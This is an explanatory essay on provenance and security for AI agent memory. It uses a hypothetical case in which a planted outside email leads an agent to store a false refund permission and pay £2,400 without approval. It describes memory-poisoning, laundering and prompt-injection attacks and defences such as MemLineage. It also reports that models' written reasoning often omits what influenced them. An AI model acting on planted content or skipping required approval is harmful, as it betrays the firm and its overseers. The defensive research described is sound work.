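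Doyle's system also prevented beliefs from supporting themselves in a circle. Agents can easily create such circles. If the clinic's software stores the agent's own messages as episodes, and the agent writes "since you're allergic to penicillin, ask about alternatives", a model may treat that message as another report of the allergy. The clinic could then delete every original source, and the allergy would stay in memory because the agent had repeated it. To prevent this, the record would have to show that the agent's message came from the memory.

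### Why-provenance and where-provenance

Database researchers worked out more exactly what it means for a result to depend on its sources. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, use the example of a travel website with one table of agencies and their phone numbers and another of tours. A query asks for the name and phone number of every agency that runs boat tours. One result is BayTours, which has one row in the agencies table (t1) and two boat tours in the other (t5 and t6). Three kinds of provenance describe this result differently:

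- Its lineage is every row that contributed: {t1, t5, t6}.
- Its why-provenance is the set of alternative combinations that are each sufficient to produce it: {t1, t5} or {t1, t6}. Each combination is a "witness".
- The where-provenance of its phone number is the one cell from which the query copied it, in row t1.

Peter Buneman and two co-authors introduced why-provenance and where-provenance in 2001. The difference between lineage and why-provenance matters for deletion. Lineage alone doesn't show that BayTours would stay in the results if record t5 were deleted but would disappear if record t1 were.

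Zep's list of episodes and the three links in the Northfield record are each a lineage in this sense. Suppose that the Northfield memory could have come from the outside email alone, or from the two internal emails together. The firm deletes the outside email as a fraud and the account manager's email in a routine clear-out. The finance email is still on the list, so Zep's rule would keep the memory, although that email doesn't mention Northfield. If the record had stored the two witnesses, the software could have detected that neither was complete and removed the memory.

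Witnesses also help with the choice between any verified parent and all of them. A reasonable rule is that a fact counts as verified if every source in at least one of its witnesses is verified:

```
verified(fact) = (v1 AND v2 AND ...) OR (w1 AND w2 AND ...) OR ...
```

Each bracket is one witness, and each letter stands for whether a source is verified. If each parent could support the fact alone, each bracket contains one source and the rule reduces to "any". If the fact needs all its parents together, there is only one bracket and the rule reduces to "all". Cheney and colleagues describe a more general version that uses multiplication for sources used together and addition for alternatives, so BayTours becomes t1·t5 + t1·t6. They report that the data-sharing system ORCHESTRA extends this algebra to filter updates by the trust assigned to their sources.

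Under this rule, a signed and verified consent form would be enough by itself, even if the patient had also mentioned the consent in an unverified chat. Zep's all-parents rule would reject the consent because of that chat. But Zep's list can't show that the form is sufficient alone, so it is safer to reject the consent until someone has checked it.

### When a language model does the derivation

A database can compute witnesses because the query is an explicit rule. Cheney and colleagues note that a result may have exponentially many witnesses, but that the database can efficiently calculate a small set that represents them all. Similarly, the reasoning program in a truth maintenance system could identify the rule it had just applied and provide the justification.

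A language model has no such rule to inspect. In principle, someone could look for the witnesses behind the Northfield memory by running Model A on every combination of emails and seeing which combinations produced it. Three emails would take seven runs, but the full batch of 40 would take more than a trillion, and each run would need repeating because the same prompt can produce different summaries. There may also be no witness among the sources, since the model may have added something it learned in training. Where-provenance often has little to describe either, because the model perhaps copied only the name "Northfield Ltd" and composed the rest of the sentence itself.

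Graphiti avoids part of this problem by normally processing one episode at a time, so when it extracts a fact from the lab report, it can log a link to that episode. However, the code on Glama also gives the model recent earlier episodes as context. If the patient answers "Yes" to "Are you allergic to penicillin?" in the intake chat, the question and answer are separate messages and so separate episodes. Under the documented rule, the fact is linked to "Yes" but may not be linked to the question that gives the answer its meaning.

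Newer versions can also put several episodes into one prompt to reduce calls to the model. According to the release notes for *getzep/graphiti v0.29.0*, each episode in the prompt has a numbered heading, and every extracted fact comes with the numbers of its source episodes. The model presumably supplies those numbers itself, so in Wang and colleagues' terms these links are declared, whereas the link is logged when the prompt contains only one episode.

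Later links also depend on a model's judgement of whether a new episode repeats or contradicts an old fact. The design is a sensible way to handle merges and contradictions, but nobody outside Zep appears to have published a test of how often Graphiti's links lead to the right episodes. Zep's post gives no accuracy figure for the links, and mdproctor's finding is about deletion.

### PROV-AGENT

Zep's documented graph links sources to facts, but it doesn't cover the prompt a model received or what an agent later did with a fact. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends W3C's PROV vocabulary to cover both. It takes some of its terms from the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools and data.

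In PROV-AGENT, each call to a model is an activity that uses a prompt and generates a response. The running of a tool is another activity, and the relation "was informed by" connects it to the model calls it relied on. Applied to the night when the firm's assistant wrote the Northfield memory, the scheme would give something like this:

```
agent(supportAssistant)
activity(modelCall)         // Model A reads the emails
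activity(saveMemory)        // the tool that stores the text

used(modelCall, prompt, -)
used(modelCall, modelA, -)
wasGeneratedBy(response, modelCall, -)
wasAttributedTo(response, supportAssistant)
wasInformedBy(saveMemory, modelCall)
wasGeneratedBy(memory, saveMemory, -)
```

The earlier graph treated Model A as the agent responsible for the memory, but in PROV-AGENT the agent is the assistant. PROV-AGENT records the model as something the call used, along with its name, provider and settings such as temperature (which controls how random the output is). This suits a firm that switches models, because the assistant keeps its identity and the record of each call shows which model was running.

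Developers record all this with Flowcept, an open-source tool. They add a one-line marker to the code of each agent tool and wrap the object the program uses to call the model. Flowcept then saves inputs, outputs, prompts and responses while the program runs, so all of these links are logged rather than declared.

Souza and colleagues tried the system on a metal 3D printing workflow under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. As the printer builds a part, sensors measure each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of different settings for the next one, and a scoring program rates them. An agent running on GPT-4o then picks a setting. Each decision affects the next, so one bad choice could spoil the layers above it. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation wasn't finished, so the evaluation used an imitation of the workflow.

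The evaluation consists of five example queries:

- trace a decision back to the first sensor data;
- show the options and the model's response for layer 2;
- retrieve the prompt and response behind a surprising decision;
- follow a decision forward to later activities;
- find where faulty data came from and where they spread.

These queries show that one graph can join an agent's prompts to the rest of a workflow, which would be laborious with separate logs. Souza and colleagues give no figures for how often the answers were right or how much the recording slowed the workflow. The query about a surprising decision helps to investigate an error but not to detect one, because someone must first notice that the model hallucinated.

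A more basic weakness of the forward query is that it returns too many decisions. Each layer's decision uses the one before it, so a search from a mistake at layer 2 will return the decision for every later layer, and a print can have thousands of layers. Some of those decisions would have been the same without the mistake, but a graph of inputs doesn't show which ones. If an agent read the same memories at the start of every session, its graph would have the same shape, and nearly everything it wrote after reading a bad memory would descend from that memory.

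## The view that records must be signed and enforced

The finance team opened the Northfield record only after the £2,400 had been paid. Security researchers want records that can stop such a payment, and neither a list of fields nor a graph can do that by itself. An attacker who can edit the list of sources can remove the outside email from it. Even if the list is accurate, Model B can still pay unless software checks the list first.

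### Memory poisoning

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them. Memory poisoning is a delayed version, in which false or hostile content gets into the agent's memory and affects later sessions. The attacker doesn't need access to the memory store, because the agent reads the attacker's text and writes the memory itself.

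The delay makes these attacks hard to investigate. It also makes them hard to clean up if the store has no provenance metadata, as Schneider points out in *Memory poisoning in AI agents*.

In *Clawed and Dangerous*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 papers relevant to the security of agents that combine tools, memory and privileged access to a computer. They found fairly mature work on attacks and benchmarks but weak coverage of the integrity of persistent memory. They also note that conventional software security has mature methods for signing and attestation, which agent researchers have barely adopted.

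### Why a valid signature is not enough

To sign a memory, software uses a secret key to compute a short code from the text. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key produced the code and that the text has not changed since. This stops an intruder who inserts a memory directly into the database, because the intruder doesn't have the secret key.

But the firm's own assistant wrote the Northfield memory. A signature would prove that the assistant wrote it and that nobody has altered it, but not that the outside email was genuine. When an agent summarizes an attacker's words, it turns text of suspicious origin into a statement with its own valid signature. Ciyan Ouyang and Rui Hou of the Chinese Academy of Sciences call this laundering in *MemLineage* (May 2026). *Compaction Laundering* (2026) found a related problem in some open-source coding agents,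 whose summaries of long conversations can lose the distinction between what the user wrote and what came from a tool.

Ouyang and Hou therefore combine signatures with lineage and add a check before risky actions. They assume that the attacker knows the whole design and controls at least one untrusted source that the agent reads, but cannot steal keys or tamper with the model or the software that runs the agent.

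### What MemLineage records

Each memory has these fields:

| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Identifier | A unique ID for the entry |
| Content | The text of the memory |
| Writer | The user, agent, tool or outside party that wrote it |
| Source hash | A hash of the original data |
| Context hash | A hash of the prompt at the time of writing |
| Trust level | A number from 0 to 3 |
| Parents and weights | The entries it may derive from, with an estimate of each one's influence |
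| Timestamp | When the software wrote it |
| Nonce | Random bytes that make each record unique |
| Signature | The writer's signature over all the other fields |

Unlike the firm's record for Northfield, this one has a trust level, the weights and the signature, but it has no field for the trigger and does not name the model. The firm's assistant would sign the same way before and after the switch from Model A to Model B, unless the firm gave each model its own key.

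The context hash is useful only with a saved copy of the prompt, just as the source hashes in the firm's own record are useful only with saved copies of the sources.

### The signature and the log

The signature covers a memory's trust level and its list of parents, so an attacker cannot change either without invalidating the signature. When the assistant retrieves a memory, the software looks up the writer's public key in a registry, uses it to check the signature, and discards the memory if the check fails.

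Signing assumes that keys stay secret, which is a strong assumption for agents that run commands with their user's full permissions. Chen and colleagues describe a scenario in which an instruction planted in a software project leads such an agent to read the developer's cloud credentials and send them out. A signing key stored where the agent could read it would be just as exposed.

Signatures also don't reveal that a memory is missing, so MemLineage has a Merkle log, which follows a 2013 specification for public logs of website certificates. The software hashes each record's ID and signature, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains, called the root. Changing or removing any record changes the root. To prove that one record belongs to a log of 256 records, the software has to supply only eight other hashes, which anyone who knows the root can use to repeat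 the calculation.

The log is append-only, so deleting a memory adds an entry instead of removing one. The new entry, called a tombstone, names the deleted memory and records the reason. If an employee had planted the Northfield memory and deleted it after the payment, the finance team would find the tombstone, and the original entry's hash would still be in the log. A firm may have a legal duty to erase personal data, which is harder to reconcile with a permanent log.

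A Merkle log gives little protection against whoever runs it. MemLineage keeps the root on the machine that runs the agent, so anyone who controls that machine could rebuild the log and compute a new root. An outside auditor could detect this only by checking the new log against a root the auditor had saved earlier.

### How a memory inherits its trust level

The trust levels are 0 for trusted, 1 for derived-trusted, 2 for derived-untrusted and 3 for external. Higher numbers mean less trust, despite the field's name. A user's own requests get 0, and web pages and documents from outside get 3. A new memory inherits its level from its parents by this rule:

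```
trust(c) = max { trust(p) : p is a parent of c, and w(p, c) > τ }

trust(c) = 0   if no parent has w(p, c) > τ
```

Here `c` is the new memory and `p` is one of its parents. The weight `w(p, c)` estimates, from 0 to 1, how strongly the parent influenced the memory, and `τ` is a threshold that the firm chooses. A memory is as risky as the riskiest parent whose weight is above `τ`. If no parent's weight is above `τ`, the memory counts as trusted.

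To apply this to Northfield, the firm first has to store each email as an entry with a trust level. Suppose it gives 0 to emails from its own staff and 3 to everything from outside. The firm has to choose these levels itself, and this choice would be a bad one if an attacker had taken over the account manager's mailbox. Ouyang and Hou also describe a semi-trusted class for the output of audited tools, but they don't give it a separate number.

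The simplest of their three ways to estimate influence gives every entry in the prompt a weight of 1. With any threshold below 1, the three refund emails then give:

```
account manager's email     trust 0    w = 1
finance team's email        trust 0    w = 1
outside email               trust 3    w = 1

trust(memory) = max(0, 0, 3) = 3
```

The memory inherits the outside email's level, although Model A wrote it and the assistant signed it. (The text of *MemLineage* describes a summary of external material as derived-untrusted, which would be 2, but the equation gives 3. The check refuses both.)

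But the full batch had 40 emails. If Model A read them all in one prompt, every memory it wrote that night would get a 3, including those that weren't based on the outside email. Estimating the weights more finely would avoid this but could also let an attack through. If the software gave the outside email a weight of 0.2 and the threshold were 0.3, the memory would get a 0 and Model B could pay. Ouyang and Hou tested those two values, and the attack succeeded.

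A high trust level also passes to later memories. If Model B reads the Northfield memory and writes "Northfield's refunds need no sign-off", the new memory gets a 3 as well. Ouyang and Hou prove that this holds for a chain of any length, provided every weight in the chain is above the threshold. At each step, the maximum includes the risky parent's level, so the result can't be lower. A single weight at or below the threshold stops the level from passing further down that chain.

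The rule doesn't prevent honest mistakes. If there had been no outside email, Model A might still have merged the two internal emails into the same memory. Both of the memory's parents would have been trusted, so it would have got a 0, and Model B would have paid the £2,400 with the system's approval.

### The check before a sensitive action

The firm lists sensitive actions, such as moving money, writing files or running code. When the assistant retrieves a memory, the software verifies its signature and its place in the log, then puts it into the prompt between markers that show its trust level. If the model then requests a sensitive action, a program called the gate looks for marked memories mentioned in the request's parameters and takes the highest trust level among them. The gate reads the markers directly, so it doesn't rely on the model to report which memories it used.

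The gate can respond in five ways:

- It allows the action if no untrusted memory is involved.
- It denies the action and informs the agent that untrusted content is involved.
- It asks the user. For Northfield, this would bring back the approval step that the memory had removed.
- It removes the untrusted memory from the prompt and has the model try again. Model B might then follow the normal procedure and ask a manager.
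- It replaces a suspect value with one from an authorised source and retries. If a planted note had supplied the recipient of a bank transfer, the gate could use the recipient on a trusted bill.

This last response, which Ouyang and Hou call authority repair, relies on rules about which sources may supply which values. For example, a trusted bill may set the recipient of a transfer, but an outside note may not, even if it appears in the prompt. The Northfield case doesn't fit these rules well because the memory supplied a permission instead of a value. To apply them, the firm would have to make approval a parameter of its refund tool and require a manager to supply it.

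How the gate matches memories to requests also matters. It should find the memory when a refund request names the memory's subject, Northfield Ltd. If the request gives only an account number and an amount, the gate might miss the memory, even though it influenced Model B just as much.

### The scripted tests

Ouyang and Hou tested three attack types against three defences. In the first type, modelled on a published attack called AgentPoison, the attacker plants a memory without a recognised key. In the second, modelled on MemoryGraft, the planted memory arrives through a path the agent accepts, so it has the agent's own signature. The third is laundering: the attacker plants only ingredients, and the agent's summary turns them into the harmful memory. In this table, 1 means the attack succeeded and 0 means it failed:

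| Defence | No recognised key | Accepted path | Laundering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Signatures only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Signatures, lineage and gate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These tests did not use a language model. A script supplied the attacker's text and the agent's behaviour, and the software treated every retrieved entry as a parent with a weight of 1. Each cell therefore shows the result of one fixed sequence, not a success rate over many different attacks. Ouyang and Hou repeated the tests 1,000 times and got identical files, which confirms that the harness is deterministic but adds no evidence about security.

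The tests show that the code works as designed, and they isolate what lineage adds to a signature. They cannot show how often a real model would write the harmful summary or act on it later, or how an attacker would adapt. Ouyang and Hou themselves found a way around the default settings. If an agent writes a memory without declaring its untrusted parent, and the software has no recent retrieval from which to infer one, the memory has no parents, so it counts as trusted and the attack succeeds. This could easily happen by accident, for instance if the firm's nightly job pasted emails straight into the prompt without storing them as entries.

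A stricter setting blocks any sensitive action based on a memory without parents. It stops this attack, but it also blocks sending an email based on a user's own stored reminder, since that reminder has no parents either.

*Experiment Results* (2026), from a project called Assay, reports a similar pattern. Delayed attacks on memory succeeded in 12 of 12 cases without protection and in 3 of 12 with hash-based integrity checks. None succeeded once the software also validated where each field came from. The test was small and the project was testing its own system, but the results are further evidence that integrity checks alone miss some attacks.

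### Tests with live models

Ouyang and Hou also ran a two-session version of the laundering attack with real models from OpenAI. In the first session, the agent saved a summary of an outside vendor's document to memory. In the second, it retrieved only the summary, and the researchers recorded whether it took the sensitive action the attacker wanted.

| Model | No defence | With MemLineage |
| --- | --- | --- |
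| gpt-5.3-codex | 25% of 20 trials (11–47%) | 0% of 20 trials (0–16%) |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 20% of 10 trials (6–51%) | 0% of 10 trials (0–28%) |
| gpt-5.2 | 0% of 10 trials | 0% of 10 trials |

The bracketed ranges are 95% confidence intervals. They overlap for both models that ever took the action, so these trials alone are weak evidence of how much the defence helps. The trials are better evidence that the scripted tests overstate the danger of an undefended agent, since the models did not act on the planted content in most trials. In a separate run with gpt-5.3-codex, none of the three scripted attacks succeeded, even without a defence. Ouyang and Hou attribute this to the harmless user request in that run, which gave the model no reason to take the action.

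For a harder test they turned to AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks with tools while planted text tries to divert it. They combined three banking tasks with two attacks to get six pairs. With default settings, the attack succeeded on one of the six without a defence and on none with any version of MemLineage. They then instructed the agent to trust workflow records in the output of its tools, which made it much easier to fool:

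| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Requests blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 |
| Signatures only | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 |
| Deny | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 |
| Remove and retry | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 31 |
| Authority repair | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 |

Denying the request stopped the theft but often left the user's bill unpaid. Removing the planted text and retrying completed more tasks, though the model kept making the same bad request. Authority repair did equally well with far fewer blocked requests, and with default settings it completed five of the six tasks. The figure for plain denial with default settings is uncertain because *MemLineage* reports four of six tasks completed in its results but two of six in its discussion.

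These runs tested the gate but not the provenance of memories, because AgentDojo has no memory that lasts between sessions. Ouyang and Hou also took the trusted payment details from the benchmark's correct answers. A real firm would need a reliable source for them, such as invoices retrieved directly from its bank, and would probably complete fewer tasks if that source had gaps.

### Harmless tasks and running costs

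A gate that refused everything would also stop every attack, so Ouyang and Hou ran four harmless tasks through the scripted harness. In two, the agent sent an email based on a trusted memory. In the other two, it answered an ordinary question from an outside document or a summary of one. MemLineage allowed all four. A version that withheld all memories from the agent also stopped the three attacks but failed all four tasks.

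Those four tasks are easy for MemLineage because none involves a sensitive action that draws on outside material. A further test had 13 cases that mixed trusted and untrusted material in one request for a sensitive action, such as paying a bill or sending an email. A gate that refused whenever the prompt contained anything untrusted completed none. MemLineage, using its rules for individual values, completed nine and blocked the attacker's value in all 13. Customers write from outside the company, so much of a support assistant's work resembles these 13 cases, and 9 of 13 is a more useful figure than 4 of 4.

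The cryptography adds little delay. Writing a memory took about 0.2 milliseconds, and checking and labelling eight retrieved memories took about 0.7, compared with roughly 100 to 1,000 milliseconds for a call to a large model. If a second model estimates the weights, though, every write needs an extra model call, which would take far longer than the signature.

Large stores may also be slower than these figures suggest. Generating a proof that a record is in the log took 0.016 milliseconds with 16 entries and 0.3 milliseconds with 256. The time rose 18-fold for a log 16 times as large, so in this code it seems to grow about in proportion to the number of entries. *MemLineage* states that it grows with the logarithm of the log's size, in which case it would only have doubled. With proportional growth, one proof from a log of 100,000 entries would take over a tenth of a second, though a better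 implementation could probably fix this.

### A warning to the model or a rule in the software

A much simpler defence is to put a warning next to each memory and let the model decide what to do. Shub Argha, an engineer at the agent-tools company Arcade.dev, calls these warnings "trust preambles". They state that the stored text was written by another agent and may be out of date. In a related talk, *The Runtime Envelope*, Argha pairs them with "provenance footers", which contain details saved when the text was written.

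The evidence for these warnings is one pair of figures from the abstract of a conference talk. Argha's *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default* reports that trust preambles cut one class of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3% in controlled testing, and acknowledges that some classes of attack remain unmitigated. The figures suggest that wording can make a large difference, but the abstract doesn't give the models, the tasks, the number of trials or the definition of contamination, so nobody could repeat the test from it or judge whether the result would apply to Northfield.

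The Agentic AI Foundation, in *Your agent's memory is a software supply chain*, reports the same result and calls it both a large improvement and "a terrible security boundary". The criticism seems right even if the numbers are accurate, because an attacker can often try more than once. If each attempt independently had a one-in-three chance of success, three attempts would give about a 70% chance of at least one success. The foundation prefers Argha's wider design, which also records who wrote each item and when, detects stale items by comparing file hashes, and assigns each item a risk based on how an agent may use it.

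In the Northfield case, Model B would see the warning "this memory derives partly from an outside email" but might still pay the refund because the customer's request sounded reasonable. Under MemLineage's rule, the refund tool would not run until the gate allowed it, regardless of Model B's output. The gate can still make mistakes, but they come from incorrect labels or matching, which engineers can test separately from the model.

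Software can also enforce a rule when it writes memories. Vaughan (2026) describes a setting in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, that excludes sessions from memory generation if they used the web or tools connected through the Model Context Protocol. This rule doesn't require estimating how much outside content influenced a memory, but it is crude. If the firm applied it to its nightly summary, one outside email would prevent the assistant from remembering anything in the other 39.

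Warnings are still useful because a gate covers only the actions on its list. If the Northfield memory led the assistant to give a customer wrong information about refunds, MemLineage would let the answer through because it involves no sensitive action. In such cases, a label that the model reads may be the only protection.

### Draft standards

MemLineage protects memories inside one firm's system. For an auditor or a bank to check them too, the parties need a shared format. Several people have proposed one to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet.

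The proposal closest to the Northfield case is by Rampalli (2026), in *Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules*. An Agent Action Capsule is a signed record of what an agent did, including actions that software blocked or that failed. The draft adds two further questions to it: whether anyone had authorised the action, and why the agent believed it should act. Each capsule could carry:

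- a reference to the authorisation for that particular action;
- a hash that fixes the state of the agent's memory when the decision was made;
- a statement that the decision used no memories in quarantine, which is where a companion draft puts content that did not come from the user's own intent;
- for a blocked action, the kind of violation that caused the block.

Only the first is compulsory, and the whole addition is optional. A capsule for the Northfield refund could record that the payment went through and claim that no quarantined memory was involved. An auditor with access to the memory records could check that claim and report it if it was false.

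In the draft's section "A Reference Is Not a Proof", Rampalli explains that including these references shows only that the firm claims an authorisation and a provenance. An auditor has to follow the references and verify what they lead to. Rampalli also cautions that an unaltered record may have been false when the software wrote it. The check on quarantined memories is also difficult because it covers the memories that "influenced the decision", and a hash of the whole memory doesn't identify which ones those were.

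This is the first version of an individual's draft, dated 5 July 2026, and it expires on 6 January 2027 unless a newer version replaces it. The IETF considers such documents work in progress. The draft's intended status is "Informational", so it would not become an internet standard even if the IETF published it as an RFC. It also depends on three other drafts, two of them by Rampalli.

A competing proposal, *Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems* (Infantado and Leroux, 2026), describes a general data model for agent memory that doesn't depend on any one provider. Another, *Signed Memory Projection Records for Verifiable AI Context Delivery* (Ferro and Schrock, 2026), focuses on retrieval. It defines a signed record of the exact text that the memory software selected and delivered, the order of the pieces, the policy behind the selection and a summary of what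 the software left out. For Northfield, this record would establish which version of the memory the software sent to Model B. Ferro and Schrock state in the draft that they do not claim the model received that text, used it or gave it any weight.

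## The view that records do not explain behaviour

Suppose the firm had kept complete, signed records of the Northfield case but had no gate to stop the payment. The trace of the refund run shows that `mem-7f3a` was in Model B's prompt when Model B paid the £2,400. A sceptic can accept the whole trace and still deny that anyone knows why Model B paid. The prompt also contained the customer's message, the system prompt and several other memories, and Model B had learned a good deal about refunds in training. Any of these might have been enough to cause the payment. The trace also doesn't show whether the memory gave Model B a good reason to pay.

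### Influence and support

Wang and colleagues distinguish between a text supporting an action and influencing it. A text supports an action if the text, taken as given, would warrant the action. Anyone who knows what the action requires can judge this by reading the text, regardless of what the agent did. A text influences an action if the action would have been different without it, which cannot be determined by reading alone.

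Either relation can hold without the other. Suppose Model A had also stored the account manager's remark that Northfield is a valued customer and should get its refunds quickly. That memory might well lead Model B to skip the approval step, although it gives no permission to do so. The system prompt might also contain a rule that a manager must approve anything over £200. That rule supports asking a manager, but it had no influence if Model B overlooked it.

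Wang and colleagues write that "a false memory item can cause an action while supporting nothing". The Northfield memory fits this less neatly, because their formal test assumes the memory's text is true. If Northfield may be refunded without approval, the payment was fine, so the memory passes the test even if it is false. The problem is in the earlier step, from the emails to the memory. The two internal emails don't establish that permission, even together, and the only email that grants it came from outside the company. An auditor who checked only the step from memory to payment would find nothing wrong. To justify the payment, the firm must be able to support every step back to a source it has reason to trust.

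Auditors can also disagree about how much support is enough. Wang and colleagues want them to agree on this in advance, since otherwise one auditor may accept £2,400 as a "small" refund and another may not.

### What software can log and what it cannot

Software can log only some of the links in a provenance graph. The model has to declare the links that most interest the finance team, or someone has to infer them.

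| Claim about the refund | How the firm can establish it |
| --- | --- |
| Model B's prompt contained the memory | The software logs it |
| The memory changed what Model B did | Someone tests it, for example by running Model B again without the memory |
| The memory justified the payment | Someone compares the texts (Model B may also assert it) |

Wang and colleagues recommend that a firm that wants an auditable agent log its steps rather than individual tokens, and spend the rest of the budget on the ability to rerun the agent and on people who can judge whether the evidence supports the claims. A finer log records more exactly what Model B received and produced, but no log, however detailed, shows what Model B would have done under different conditions. Without reruns, they say, auditors can reconstruct events but can't make causal claims about them.

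### Asking the model why it acted

It would be much easier to ask Model B why it paid, or to read the reasoning it wrote before paying. Suppose it had written, "Approval not required for this customer, per stored policy." That statement is also text the model produced, so it may not give the real reason for the payment, even though it appears to. Wang and colleagues classify a link based on such a statement as declared, because a model can act on a memory it never mentions.

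Experiments have found that a model's written reasoning often omits information that influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Both models are now old, and answering multiple-choice questions differs from handling refunds, but a memory in a prompt is much like one of those hints. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

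Citations have a similar weakness. A reader who compares a cited memory with Model B's decision can tell whether the memory supports the decision, but not whether Model B would have made the same decision without it.

In *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, the consultant Mark Neely (2026) argues that an agent's confident explanation of a transaction is worth very little in a dispute, where people want to know who authorised the transaction and within what limits. This is an opinion piece without data, but it seems right about refunds, because a customer or a court would have no reason to accept Model B's explanation.

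Giving the whole trace to another model and asking what went wrong is also less reliable than it looks. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best method of this kind named the responsible step about 14% of the time on Who&When, an early benchmark. Higher scores can also mislead, because always blaming the last step is correct 67–96% of the time on existing test sets, according to a finding cited in *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026). In the Northfield trace, the last important step is the call to the refund tool. The finance team would learn nothing from blaming that call, because Model B had already decided to pay.

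### What an explanation of the refund needs

To explain the payment, the finance team needs five things:

1. The retrieval query, meaning the search that the software ran when Northfield asked for its money. If the query was "Northfield refund approval", it's no surprise that the memory came up.
2. The memories that the search returned, with their versions. There may have been others about Northfield.
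3. The full prompt, including the system prompt and the customer's message, in the order in which Model B received them.
4. The action, with its details: which tool Model B called, for how much, and whether it asked anyone first.
5. A test of what Model B does when everything else is the same but the memory is missing.

Wang and colleagues would add the sources behind each memory, the search's relevance scores and whether each memory was still valid at the time. Software can log the first four items, but the fifth is an experiment that the firm has to run.

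Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody should blame an agent's history for its behaviour without an executed counterfactual, or a method checked against such tests. They object that a label assigned by reading a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. They had two language-model coders review 41 papers on agent failures. One coder found a single paper that restored a saved state partway through a run and let the same agent continue, and the other found three.

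### Replay with and without the memory

In a replay, the firm restores the situation just before Model B decided, runs Model B many times with the memory in the prompt, and then runs it many times without. The following numbers are invented:

```
with the memory:      18 payments in 20 runs  =  90%
without the memory:    3 payments in 20 runs  =  15%

estimated effect:     90% - 15%  =  75 percentage points
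```

Twenty runs on each side is a small sample, so the size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46 to 87 points. Chance alone is still very unlikely to explain the effect.

The 75 points describe how Model B tends to behave in this situation, but the finance team wants to know about one refund. If the memory never makes Model B less willing to pay, about 3 of the 18 payments would have happened anyway and the other 15 depended on the memory. The chance that this payment depended on the memory is then 15 in 18, or about 83%. The team can't be certain, because it can't rerun the original occasion.

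Yes-or-no counts also leave out useful detail. In the runs without the memory, Model B might ask a manager, refuse the refund or pay a smaller amount, and the firm would want to know which. Wang and colleagues distinguish whether a step happens from how the agent carries it out, because different safeguards act on each.

The firm could skip the replays and compare past refunds in its logs, but only if the logs contain suitable comparisons. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) notes more generally that the retrieval process determines which memory effects anyone can learn from observed data. If the software retrieved the Northfield memory every time Northfield asked for a refund, the logs from that period contain no Northfield refunds handled without it. The firm could look at other customers, but they differ from Northfield in more than the memory.

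The choice of edit matters as well. Deleting the memory is the obvious one, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish four others, which for Northfield might look like this:

| Edit | Example | What it tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repair the error | "Small refunds to Northfield Ltd need no approval." | Whether the missing word "small" mattered |
| Change the stated source | The same words, labelled as coming from an outside email | Whether the provenance label mattered |
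| Substitute neutral text of the same length | "Northfield Ltd moved to a new office in Leeds." | Whether the content mattered, as opposed to there being a memory at all |
| Insert the error elsewhere | The same permission, added to another customer's run | Whether the memory has this effect in other cases |

### Experiments that remove or edit memories

The third edit in that table is important. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems whose agents learn from their own past work. Some of the memories were raw, step-by-step records of earlier successful runs, and others were lessons a model had condensed from such runs. The researchers removed, blanked, shuffled or garbled memories, or swapped in irrelevant ones, and measured how often the agents still succeeded.

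Damaging the raw records usually hurt performance a lot, while damaging the condensed lessons often made almost no difference, even with larger models. In ReasoningBank, a system that stores only condensed lessons, removing them lowered success on all four groups of web tasks. But replacing them with irrelevant advice, or even with strings of symbols such as "%$#&", had little effect and sometimes helped slightly. A firm that tested only deletion would conclude that the lessons mattered, when most of the benefit may have come from having some text in that position.

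The result also depends on the task. On two sets of 100 multi-step factual questions, no edit to either kind of memory changed the number of correct answers by more than five. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model already had enough knowledge to answer without the memories.

This is good evidence for the sceptic, since a trace would have shown all of those lessons in the prompt. But it doesn't show that Model B ignored the Northfield memory. The condensed lessons in these experiments were mostly general advice, while the Northfield memory grants a specific permission to a named customer, which is much easier to act on. The experiments also mainly measured task success, so an agent that reached the same result by a different route would seem to have ignored the change. Memories can also do harm. Zhao and colleagues examined web tasks on which an agent succeeded without the lessons but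 failed with them. On shopping sites, about a third of those failures by Gemini 2.5 Flash came from relying on wrong assumptions in the lessons, for instance by following an outdated pattern without checking the page.

Other experiments have found large effects from edited histories. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe one by Jiayuan Liu and colleagues, who replaced most of the record of an 80-round game with invented rounds in which the players had cooperated. One model's rate of cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4%, though weaker models changed less. In another, Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented the same words as text from a user, a tool or a memory. Models became 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct the claims explicitly. Provenance labels may therefore themselves affect a model's behaviour if the software shows them to it.

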